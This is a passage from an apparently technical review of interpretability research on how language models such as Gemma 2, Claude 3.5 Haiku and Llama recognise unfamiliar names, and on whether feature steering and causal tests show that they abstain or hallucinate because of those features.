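Steering also changed the model's answers to individual questions. When Ferrando and colleagues asked where LeBron James was born, the model correctly answered Akron, Ohio. With the unknown-entity feature added, it replied that it couldn't provide real-time information, including personal details such as birthplaces. Without steering, the model abstained when asked when Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, was born. With the known-entity feature added, it described him as a professional baseball player and gave his date of birth as August 1, 1994.

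When the model was asked for the birthplace of a player named Leo Barnhorst, its answer changed with the strength of the steering. The model does not know this player, and without steering it answered "Berlin, Germany". At strengths of 200 and 300 it said that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find anyone of that name. At 500 it replied that the question was about a professional soccer player. From 700 upwards its replies began with stray characters or broken words. The main experiments used strengths between 400 and 550, close to the point where this model's replies stop making sense.

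Ferrando and colleagues also ran a test that adds nothing to the model. They took every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream and removed the part of it that points along the unknown-entity direction $d$, a row vector of length 1:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^\top d.$$

After this change, no component can write along that direction at any layer or position. Abstention fell sharply, so the direction seems to be necessary for much of the model's abstention. Steering had shown only that a large push along the direction is enough to cause abstention. Removing the direction gives better evidence than steering, because an oversized signal can't explain the result. However, in a model that packs many features into overlapping directions, the change may also remove information unrelated to unfamiliar names.

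### Less attention to unfamiliar names

When a model has no facts about a name, it has nothing to retrieve. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 attends less to such names, and that the two features can change how much it attends to a name.

They first used activation patching to find the heads involved in recall, and the process resembled what Geva and colleagues had found in older models. One of the later heads, in layer 18, extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "Reggae" for the song "Boombastic".

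Such heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature at the name reduced their attention to it, even when the name was known. Adding the known-entity feature increased it. Any large disturbance might have changed attention, so each feature was compared with ten randomly chosen ones at the same layer and strength, on 100 prompts. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine of them. These tests used a strength of 100, at most a quarter of that in the abstention experiments.

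The effect probably works through the attention key, since a feature at the name can make that position a better or worse match for attention heads that retrieve properties. Lindsey and colleagues could not have seen this in Haiku, because their attribution graphs hold attention fixed.

The unknown-entity feature could make the model decline to answer in two ways. It might act as a signal to decline, or it might block the model from recalling facts about LeBron James, so that it has no answer to give. The steering experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

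### Why features from a base model affect a chat model

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 as it processed ordinary text. Nobody had trained that model to decline questions, yet its features strongly affect whether the chat model declines them. They conclude that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

This is plausible because such a signal would help even a base model predict text. When the model has no facts about a person, it will predict better by relying on the wording of the sentence than by trying to recall facts from the name. The signal would therefore develop without any reward for honesty. Developers who later train the model to decline when it lacks the facts need only strengthen a connection between that signal and phrases for declining, which takes less change than building a new detector.

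The experiments show that the chat model responds to the direction, but they don't trace how training made the connection. Features don't always carry over this well from a base model to its finetuned version. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that this depends on the model and on how its developers finetuned it.

### The default circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

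Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Its reply begins with "I", the first word of "I apologize", with a probability of 99.7%. They traced this word back through an attribution graph and found two competing paths.

One path leads from features for sport to features that promote naming a sport, much like the general path in the research model's graph for Michael Jordan. The other runs through a group of *can't-answer features*, which are ordinarily active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information. These features promote the apology, and on this question they outweigh the path towards a sport.

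The can't-answer features get their input mainly from two sources. The first is a set of features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, whatever the user asks. From this, Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model declines any question unless something prevents it. The second is a group of *unknown-name features*. The pieces of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate this group, so the model seems to treat names as unfamiliar by default too.

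When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate *known-answer* and *known-entity features*, which respond when a user asks about something the assistant is likely to know. These features and some of the Jordan features keep the model from declining through negative edges to the can't-answer features. The can't-answer features reach only 10% of their level on the Batkin question, and the unknown-name features only 4%. With these features so weak, the model gives "Basketball" a probability of 99.9%.

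The circuit would also explain why Haiku guessed pickleball when given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text. Without the conversation format, the can't-answer features lose their default input, and the path towards naming a sport determines the output.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the can't-answer features switch on when their total input exceeds 2.5.

| Prompt | Conversation format | Unknown name | Known answer | Total | Can't-answer features |
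|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin, as a question in a chat | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | On |
| Jordan, as a question in a chat | 3 | 0 | −6 | −3 | Off |
| Batkin, as plain text | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Off |

The labels on the feature groups depend on the theory more than they may appear to. The unknown-name features are active on last names quite generally, and Lindsey and colleagues identified them as features for *unknown* names because of their role in the circuit. The interventions therefore matter more than the labels.

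### Invented sports and expressions of doubt

The experimenters raised or lowered each group's value in the original model. The multiples below are relative to the group's highest value on the two unaltered questions.

| Question | Group changed | Multiple | How the reply begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | "I", starting an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | Can't-answer | −10 | "Chess" (39%) |
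| Batkin | Known-answer | +5 | "Chess" (51%), "Tennis" (14%) |
| Batkin | Unknown-name | −20 | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | Can't-answer | +20 | "I", starting to decline (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
| Jordan | Known-answer | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91%) |
| Jordan | Unknown-name | +20 | "Basketball" (99%) |

All three changes to the Batkin question made the model name a sport, and it always favoured chess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents this as causing the model to hallucinate "quite consistently". The general path explains why the answer is a sport, but not why the model preferred chess when it had offered pickleball in plain text.

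Raising the known-answer features also reduced both the can't-answer and the unknown-name features to about a third of their normal level or less, as the graph predicts. On the Jordan question, suppressing the known-answer features produced words that express doubt about a fact the model certainly has, though not a normal apology.

Results were similar when Haiku was asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project. It replied that it could not do so with confidence. With the known-answer features at 5 times their reference value, it described him as a researcher who had written several papers but still declined to give a title. At 15 times, it described him as an American author and credited him with an invented work on business ethics, "The Batson Principle". This gradual change makes it less likely that a single extreme setting simply broke the model.

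The intervention in the last row of the table did not have the predicted effect. If unknown-name features promote the can't-answer features, raising the unknown-name features to 20 times their normal level should make the model decline the Jordan question. In the invented example, their contribution would rise from 0 to 40 and the total from −3 to 37, far above the threshold. In the experiment, the can't-answer features stayed at 8% of their level on the Batkin question, and the model kept answering "Basketball". At higher settings, the model broke down before it declined.

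Yet suppressing the unknown-name features on the Batkin question did make the model answer. The can't-answer features may need both active unknown-name features and the absence of a known answer. In that case, the effects of the connections would not add up as they do in an attribution graph. Alternatively, the connection from the unknown-name features to the can't-answer features may be much weaker in the original model than in the copy.

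Another result casts doubt on the idea that refusal is the default. When the experimenters suppressed only the unknown-name features on the Batkin question, the can't-answer features fell to 7% of their normal level. If the format of a conversation were enough to keep the can't-answer features on, more of their activity should have remained. The setting of −20 may explain the drop, since it does much more than remove the unknown-name input. Setting the unknown-name features to zero would be a fairer test, as would tracing a question that contains no name.

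The strength of the interventions is a problem for all of these results. In the Dallas experiments, a multiple of −2 was enough to change the state capital the model named. Here Lindsey and colleagues needed multiples between 5 and 20, positive or negative, and they conclude that they have found "only a part of the story". Che and Li investigated the same concern in Gemma 2 by testing the features Ferrando and colleagues had found within those features' natural range.

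### How well the two studies fit together

Lindsey and colleagues think their circuit supports Ferrando and colleagues' findings on Gemma 2. The agreement is notable because the teams studied models from different companies with different tools. Ferrando and colleagues compared thousands of names and picked out the features that best separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones, while Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from single answers. Both teams found features for each kind of name, and both could use them to make a model decline a question it had answered, or invent an answer to one it had declined.

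But Gemma 2 matches only part of the circuit. If familiar names switch off a default refusal, adding the known-entity feature should make abstention rare. Raising the known-answer features in Haiku cut the chance of declining the Batkin question from 99.7% to 9%. In Gemma 2, adding the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly, and abstention seems to depend mostly on the unknown-entity feature. This may be partly because the Gemma experiment used a single feature from a base model, while the Haiku experiment used a group of features that respond to questions put to an assistant. The two models may also have different defaults, with Haiku declining unless its known-answer features are active and Gemma 2 answering unless its unknown-entity feature is active.

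*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 features and found one that promotes the opening word of a typical refusal, but no comparable feature for wrong answers. This indirectly supports the idea that abstention is the active process, and that a model hallucinates when nothing stops it from answering, without a separate mechanism for hallucination.

### A primitive form of self-knowledge

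The strongest version of the claim is that chat models have a simple kind of knowledge about what they know. On this account, a model learning to predict text develops features that indicate whether it has stored facts about a name. Chat training then makes the model decline by default unless those features indicate that it has such facts. Ferrando and colleagues describe the features as possible "internal representations about their own capabilities", and Lindsey and colleagues write that the circuit could underlie a simple form of *metacognition*, the ability to assess one's own thinking.

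This account explains why one model guesses in plain text but abstains in a chat, and why a model can treat a known name as unknown when it is misspelled. It also predicts that models will hallucinate about familiar names. Lindsey and colleagues report one such case, in which Haiku credits the researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 yes-or-no questions about whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "yes" even for names it had no facts about. Adding the unknown-entity feature to known names weakened this preference, and adding the known-entity feature to unknown names strengthened it slightly. So the features influence the model's answers about its own knowledge, but those answers are not a reliable guide to the state of the features.

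Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness or only a plausible guess, based on the name, about what the model is likely to know. In at least one case, similar features followed what a character would know rather than what the model knows. A 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how "I don't know" features became more active when a prompt led the model to play a preschool child, although the model knows the answer when it isn't playing the child.

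## Whether the model uses these features or is only steered by them

The experiments on Gemma 2 and Haiku pushed features well beyond the values they take on ordinary prompts. Che and Li argue that such experiments show a feature can change what a model does, but not that the model relies on the feature when nobody interferes.

A feature can steer a model even if the model's normal decisions don't depend on it. Suppose a model abstains whenever an internal score exceeds 10. For unknown names, one signal adds 20 to the score and a separate feature adds 1. Neither adds anything for known names. The feature distinguishes the two kinds of name perfectly, and an experimenter who sets it to 20 times its usual value for unknown names can make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan. But removing the feature wouldn't change any of the model's normal decisions.

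### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li distinguish four claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's values differ between known and unknown names | The difference recurs on names that played no part in choosing the feature |
| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Steering works, at a value the experimenter has measured |
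| Sufficiency | The feature's ordinary values can produce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The behaviour depends on the feature's ordinary values | Removal or downstream rescue |

The tests for sufficiency and use start from two matched questions, such as who directed a known film and who directed an unknown one. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of questions on which the model abstains. The index $i$ is 0 for questions about known names and 1 for questions about unknown ones, and $j$ shows in the same way which kind of name the feature's value comes from. Without an edit the two indices match, so the difference in behaviour that needs explaining is

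$$\Delta = p_{11} - p_{00}.$$

*Installation* copies the feature's value from the question about the unknown name into the question about the known one. *Removal* copies it the other way. Each result is a fraction of the natural difference:

$$\text{installation} = \frac{p_{01} - p_{00}}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{p_{11} - p_{10}}{\Delta}.$$

*Downstream rescue* begins with an edit at an earlier layer that makes the model abstain less on unknown names. The experimenter leaves that edit in place and restores the feature to its original value at a later layer. If $p_{\text{edit}}$ is the share of abstentions with the earlier edit alone and $p_{\text{restored}}$ the share after restoration, then

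$$\text{rescue} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{edit}}}{p_{11} - p_{\text{edit}}}.$$

A rescue score near 1 means the earlier edit had its effect through the feature. The removal test can miss a feature if other components are redundant with it, and the rescue test can miss one that works only together with other components, so Che and Li measure use by the larger of the two scores.

They applied all three tests to the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They first used a *familiarity direction* instead of a single feature. This direction is the difference between the model's average state for unknown names and its average state for known ones. They measured it in layer 15 at the last token of the name, then counted abstentions on 148 matched pairs of questions.

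| Question | Edit | Abstentions out of 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Known name | None | 45 |
| Known name | Value from the unknown name (installation) | 56 |
| Unknown name | None | 86 |
| Unknown name | Value from the known name (removal) | 61 |
| Unknown name | Earlier edit in layer 8 | 64 |
| Unknown name | Earlier edit, then original value restored (rescue) | 66 |

The natural difference is 86 − 45 = 41 abstentions. Installation adds 11, for a score of 11/41 = 0.27, and removal eliminates 25, for a score of 25/41 = 0.61. The earlier edit eliminates 22 and restoration recovers only 2 of them, so the rescue score is 2/22 = 0.09. At this token, abstention depends heavily on the familiarity direction, but the direction's value is not enough by itself to make the model abstain as often as it does on unknown names.

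### The published features within their natural range

Before testing the features published by Ferrando and colleagues, Che and Li checked that the original results held up. On 800 names not used to select the features, the known-entity feature correctly ordered a random pair of one known and one unknown name about 87% of the time, and the unknown-entity feature did so about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

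Steering also increased abstention. On 400 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-entity feature at a strength of 400 raised the abstention rate from 33% to 79%. The original scoring method, which searches for standard phrases, would have given 92% instead of 79%, presumably because it also counts replies that express doubt and then answer as abstentions.

The next experiment used 400 other questions about unknown names and set the unknown-entity feature to a chosen value at only the last token of each name.

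| Value of the feature | How ordinary the value is | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Median 4.8, maximum 31.7 | 37.0% |
| 15.5 | Near the 95th percentile | 38.5% |
| 117.8 | Nearly four times the maximum | 49.0% |

The value within the natural range added 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it may have had no effect. The value beyond the range added 12 points.

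Che and Li suggest that very large edits may act through parts of the model that ordinary values never engage. This experiment doesn't show that, because the results also fit a proportional response. Moving the feature from its median to 15.5 is about a tenth of the way to 117.8, so a proportional response would be about a tenth of 12 points, or 1.2. The feature may act in the same way at both values and have little influence.

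The original steering also brought the feature to about 118 at the name, but it raised abstention by 46 points, compared with 12 in this experiment. Steering also adds the feature's direction at the tokens after the name, up to the start of the reply, so most of its effect seems to come from those later tokens. Nobody has tested the feature at natural values there.

Setting a feature to a high but ordinary value doesn't reproduce the difference between a known name and an unknown one, so Che and Li also swapped feature values within the 148 pairs. Installing the unknown-entity feature's value in the known-name questions made 13 switch from an answer to an abstention and 8 switch the other way. Dividing the net change of 5 by the natural difference of 41 gives a score of 0.12. Removal scored 0.07. For the known-entity feature, installation scored 0.05 and removal 0.20.

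All four intervals include zero. The largest effect came from copying the high known-entity value of a familiar name into a question about an unfamiliar one, which made 13 replies switch from abstaining to answering and 5 switch the other way. The net change is in the direction expected if familiarity suppresses abstention, and its interval only just reaches zero.

Steering that was too weak is unlikely to explain these low scores. Adding one unit of the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream raises the feature's measured value by only about 0.28, so the experimenters added about 3.5 units for each unit of increase they wanted.

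### One game, two names

The *alias test* checks the known-entity feature by changing the name a question uses for an entity. A model may do better on "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" than on "What genre is BFP4F?", although both refer to the same video game. On 500 such pairs, using the common name instead of the rare alias raised Gemma 2's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and also raised the known-entity feature's activation.

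Che and Li then kept the rare alias in the question and copied information from the run with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the name's last token, in the feature's layer, raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full gain. Copying only the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6).

The result rules out the idea that this feature carries the benefit of a familiar name, but it provides less evidence about abstention. To name the game's genre, the model needs facts about the game, which the whole residual stream contains but a general familiarity signal doesn't. The known-entity feature could still help later attention heads fetch facts, as the attention experiments on Gemma 2 suggest, but the token of a rare alias may hold few facts to fetch.

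### Opposite patterns in Llama and Gemma

Che and Li also built a familiarity direction for the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 and tested it on 400 pairs. They added a published set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, as a case where the answer should be clear. These features help the model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses".

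| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

In Llama, installing the direction's value raised abstention on known names from 120 to 280 out of 400, close to the 299 for unknown names. But removing it on unknown names lowered abstention only from 299 to 287. We would expect this if Llama had several signals of unfamiliarity, each enough to make it abstain. In Gemma, removal had a larger effect than installation, so the direction may have to combine with something else before the model abstains.

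Redundant signals don't fully explain the Llama results. If the familiarity direction's value is enough to make the model decline questions about known names, restoring it in layer 15 after an edit in layer 12 should bring back most of the lost abstentions, but it brought back only 13 of 50. The layer 12 edit may have worked mainly by changing other information and left the familiarity direction close to its original value, in which case restoring it would have changed little.

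The agreement features pass every test on nouns not used to select them. This shows that sparse autoencoder features can account for nearly all of a behaviour at the values they naturally take. Random sets of features, matched for number and how often they are active, changed the preference between the two verb forms by at most 0.65 logits, compared with a natural difference of 7.32.

But this comparison favours the agreement features in several ways. Those 147 features span six layers, while the entity tests changed one feature in one layer. The two sentences in each agreement pair differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, while a known film and an unknown one differ in many ways. The agreement test also measures a continuous score, which is less noisy than counting abstentions.

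The scores also depend on how the experimenter sets the feature values. For the scores in the table, Che and Li added each agreement feature's direction to the residual stream, which produces the requested values only approximately. When they instead searched for an edit that produced those values almost exactly, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the autoencoder's description of it, so an edit that produces more accurate feature values can still move the residual stream further from its normal state.

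### Detecting an invented name without acting on it

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap by testing whether the direction that best detects an unknown name is also the one that makes a model decline to answer. They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier separated questions about invented names from questions about real ones without error, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time.

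One sparse autoencoder feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't change how often the model declined to answer. The average difference between the model's states on invented and real names separates the two groups perfectly, but adding that difference made the model decline less often.

Galeone and colleagues also compared two directions taken from the model's output weights. One contrasts cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris", and separates invented names from real ones. The other contrasts refusing words such as "cannot" with compliant ones such as "Yes". Their cosine similarity is 0.12, while unrelated directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Some of that slight overlap may come from the word lists, since "I" is in both the cautious and refusing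 lists and "The" is in both the confident and compliant lists.

Galeone and colleagues take the large angle as a sign that detecting an unknown name and declining to answer are separate computations, though they accept that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work. The angle alone can't establish that the computations are separate, because a later layer can read a signal along one direction and write its result along a completely different one, as when features for Texas lead to the output "Austin". In Llama 3.2 1B the angle is almost as large, with a cosine of 0.20, but the model declined all the questions about invented names and still answered those about real ones, so information about the name must somehow affect whether it declines.

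The steering failures in Gemma are therefore the more useful part of their evidence, though most of the experiments use only 20 to 55 questions per condition. The names are also easier to tell apart than those in Ferrando and colleagues' data, since "Norlandia" looks invented but an obscure basketball player's name looks ordinary.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason before answering. The best single feature, in layer 31, scored 0.81 at distinguishing known from unknown names, where chance is 0.5. A simple classifier that uses the whole internal state scored 0.89, which was not reliably better. Steering the model with the feature didn't improve its choice of when to decline.

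Switching off 200 features together had a large effect, far larger than switching off 200 random ones. When Vicentino checked the answers on known names, wrong ones had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to none. The edit had made the model invent more without improving its judgment of what it knew. An experimenter who measured only whether the model answered might have reported a successful test of a familiarity mechanism. The starting figure of 8% is also surprisingly low for names that are supposed to be known, so these results provide little evidence about how the model treats facts it can reliably recall.

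*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) shows that a model can still produce a behaviour while the features chosen to suppress it stay fixed. So even if a feature controls a behaviour, the model may have other ways to produce it.

### What a push may be doing

If strong steering doesn't imitate the model's own computation, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests that it may instead select the opening words of the reply, and the rest follows from them.

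The experiment used 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. A vector pointing towards refusal, slightly smaller in magnitude than the model's internal state, was added to that state once, at the last token of the prompt. This made 97% of the replies open with words typical of a refusal, mostly "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without editing its internal state, also led to a refusal about a third of the time.

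Three quite different directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, had similar effects. One came from a classifier, one from a sparse autoencoder feature and one from a direct search for whatever made the opening words most likely. The classifier's direction had to be applied about twice as strongly as the autoencoder feature. If several directions can produce the same behaviour, steering the model with one of them doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

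A push could also trigger abstention meant for other situations. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* offers some support for this.

That 2026 paper reports partial overlap among the directions for declining ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. Steering a model strongly along one of them might therefore make it decline for reasons unrelated to the name.

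Steering can succeed without extreme strength. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* reports that, in Gemma 2 2B, pushes of about 0.3 and 0.9 times the length of the state turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a stronger effect in the newer Gemma-4-12B, using questions in Polish about athletes. Pushing the model's state towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies. The first push was about 0.4 times the length of the state vector, and the second about 0.13 times. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and often garbled the text.

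These pushes are much smaller than those in the original Gemma 2 experiments, which were twice the state's length. But even a push that is small relative to the whole state can move it far outside its natural range along one direction. Brzezinka also applied the push at every token, including those the model had just generated, and notes that showing natural use would require either edits confined to the prompt or evidence that the effect passes through the familiarity signal.

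The same study also tested models from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3. A classifier could tell real names from invented ones fairly well from the internal states of the largest model it tested in each family, but these models didn't use that information to abstain. Each gave 1,600 answers without declining once.

### What defenders of the features can reply

The published features might score low only because each is a fragment of a larger mechanism. A sparse autoencoder can easily split one signal among many features, and Ferrando and colleagues steered with one feature at a time. The tests on Gemma support this explanation. At the same token and on the same 148 pairs, removing the familiarity direction eliminated 25 abstentions, while removing the unknown-entity feature's contribution eliminated 3. Information about familiarity at that token does affect whether the model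 abstains, but this feature carries little of it. The direction is imprecise, though, because it includes anything that differs on average between known and unknown names.

Another reply is that a model can compensate for an edit. If later layers rebuild a missing signal from other information, the removal score will understate how much the model normally relies on that signal. This could explain Llama's removal score of 0.07. It less easily explains the low installation scores in Gemma, because there the experimenters added a signal instead of removing one.

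The result also depends on the location of the edit. A test at the last token of a name can't detect a feature that affects the answer at the end of the question. Che and Li showed this problem with a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to a natural value at one late token raised refusals by 29 percentage points, so their method can detect a strong effect at natural values. But removing it at that one place lowered refusals by only 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

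Gemma 2 abstained far less often when Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction everywhere. This therefore remains the best evidence that the model uses the direction, even if the edit also removed some unrelated information, and the one-token tests don't contradict it.

Finally, 148 pairs is a small sample. The interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could account for a third of the natural difference or none of it, but almost certainly not most of it. Narrowing the margin of error from about 0.22 to 0.05 would take roughly 2,900 pairs, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

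### An experiment that could decide

The missing experiment would test a group of familiarity features together. Researchers would choose the group using one set of names, then swap the features' natural values between several thousand new pairs of questions. They would make the swaps at the name and every later prompt token, in every layer where the features occur, but not in the reply. Editing several layers at once would make it harder for the model to rebuild the signal.

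The experiment would need two comparisons. Editing random groups of equally active features would show how much any edit of that size changes the model's behaviour. Swapping the familiarity direction at the same places would show how much of the effect the chosen features miss. The researchers would also have to count correct answers, since Vicentino's result shows that an edit can make a model answer more often by damaging its stored knowledge.

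If familiarity features control abstention in ordinary use, installing the group should make the model decline many questions about known names, and removing it should make the model answer many questions about unknown ones. If the group has no more effect than random features at natural values, but strong steering with it still works, experimenters can use the features to change the model's behavior, but abstention normally depends on something else. A large effect from the familiarity direction but not from the group would suggest a real mechanism that the sparse autoencoder failed to capture.

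## Whether recognising a name is the same as knowing the answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher known for his work on deep learning. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a very well-known paper in that field that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher it had less information about, the model declined to answer.

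A familiar name may switch off the default refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact. On the Batson question, two features that seem to represent unknown names helped activate the can't-answer features, and none of the known-answer features from the Michael Jordan question were active. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the can't-answer features. This left little to stop the model from answering, and a famous deep-learning paper was a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher.

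When the experimenters raised the known-answer features on the Batson question, Haiku invented a publication. Suppressing the active known-answer and known-entity features on the Karpathy question raised the unknown-name and can't-answer features, and the model eventually declined to answer. This took substantial suppression, so the result has the same weakness as the other strong interventions on this circuit.

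It is also unclear whether these features respond only to the name. They may have been weaker for Karpathy because he is less famous than Jordan, or because they partly reflect whether the model has the fact. Researchers could test this by asking Haiku a question about Karpathy that it can answer. If the features were equally active on both questions, they would be responding to the name.

It is easy to confuse whether a name is familiar to a model, whether the model has stored the fact, and whether its answer is right. Haiku recognised Karpathy's name but answered wrongly, and it may or may not have stored the title of a paper he did write. The error was a failure of recall if it had stored one, and a guess if it hadn't.

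Ferrando and colleagues chose the entity features in Gemma 2 by sorting whole names into known and unknown, so the features reflect familiarity with a name. A basketball player can count as known even if the model gets his date of birth wrong.

### Hallucinations that draw on real knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests whether a model can hallucinate through the same internal process it uses to recall facts. The researchers gave 12,293 prompts based on Wikidata facts to two models of similar size, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. PRISM distinguishes recall from guesses and heuristic answers, whereas this study divides wrong answers into two kinds.

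An *associated hallucination* draws on something the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because its training text often mentions the two together. An *unassociated hallucination* has little to do with the subject, as when a model with no information about a Brenda Johnston gives Portland as her birthplace.

To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $P$ is the normal distribution of probabilities over the next token and $Q$ is the distribution with the name blocked, the change is

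$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}.$$

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if blocking the name makes no difference. A hallucination counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers.

Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations (errors that drew on knowledge of the subject) and 7,381 unassociated ones. The associated kind made up 16% of its errors and 14% of Mistral's. This share was much higher for well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Among the least viewed subjects, 5% of Llama 3's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. Among the most viewed, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Llama 3 made fewer errors about the most viewed subjects, but 29% of those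 errors were associated hallucinations, compared with about 1% for the least viewed.

Llama 3's internal activity was very similar for associated hallucinations and correct answers. The vectors at the name were about the same length for both, but about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations in layers 10 to 15. Attention also carried about as much information from the name to the end of the prompt for associated hallucinations as for correct answers.

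The researchers then compared the states at the last token across prompts of the same kind. In early layers, the cosine similarity between these states was about 0.9. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. This makes sense if information about each subject moves the state in its own direction. When little of that information arrives, the wording that the prompts share has more influence.

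Some of this resemblance follows from how the researchers chose the groups. They acknowledge that the attention result is expected, because they used attention to sort the hallucinations. They treat a separate test, in which they corrupted the states at the name, as independent confirmation, but the two tests are closely related because information at the name can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. The cut-off is also fairly strict. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so some "unassociated" hallucinations may depend on the name as much as those correct answers do.

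A model can also mistake one person for another. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt about the little-known Elon Ganor. The familiar name "Elon", together with the word "tech", leads the model to facts about Elon Musk instead.

### What hallucination detectors pick up

Many methods for detecting hallucinations train a classifier on a model's internal states. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested several of these methods on each kind of hallucination separately. It also tested two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the number of page views for the subject. Each test set contained 200 correct answers and 200 hallucinations.

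The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of one correct answer and one hallucination. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Llama 3, associated | Llama 3, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
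| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the model's internal states do, even though page views contain no information about the model or its answer. A detector could therefore score well on a typical set of questions just by recognising obscure subjects.

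Page views and answer probability are useless for detecting associated hallucinations. The state at the last token still scores 0.69 for Llama 3, so it contains some information about whether the answer is right. But a detector with that score would rank nearly a third of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order, which is far too unreliable for most purposes.

The researchers then tried to train Llama 3 to abstain. They used 1,000 prompts that had led to hallucinations, with a refusal as the new target, and 1,000 prompts with correct answers that the model was meant to keep giving. They tested the trained model on 200 new prompts of each kind.

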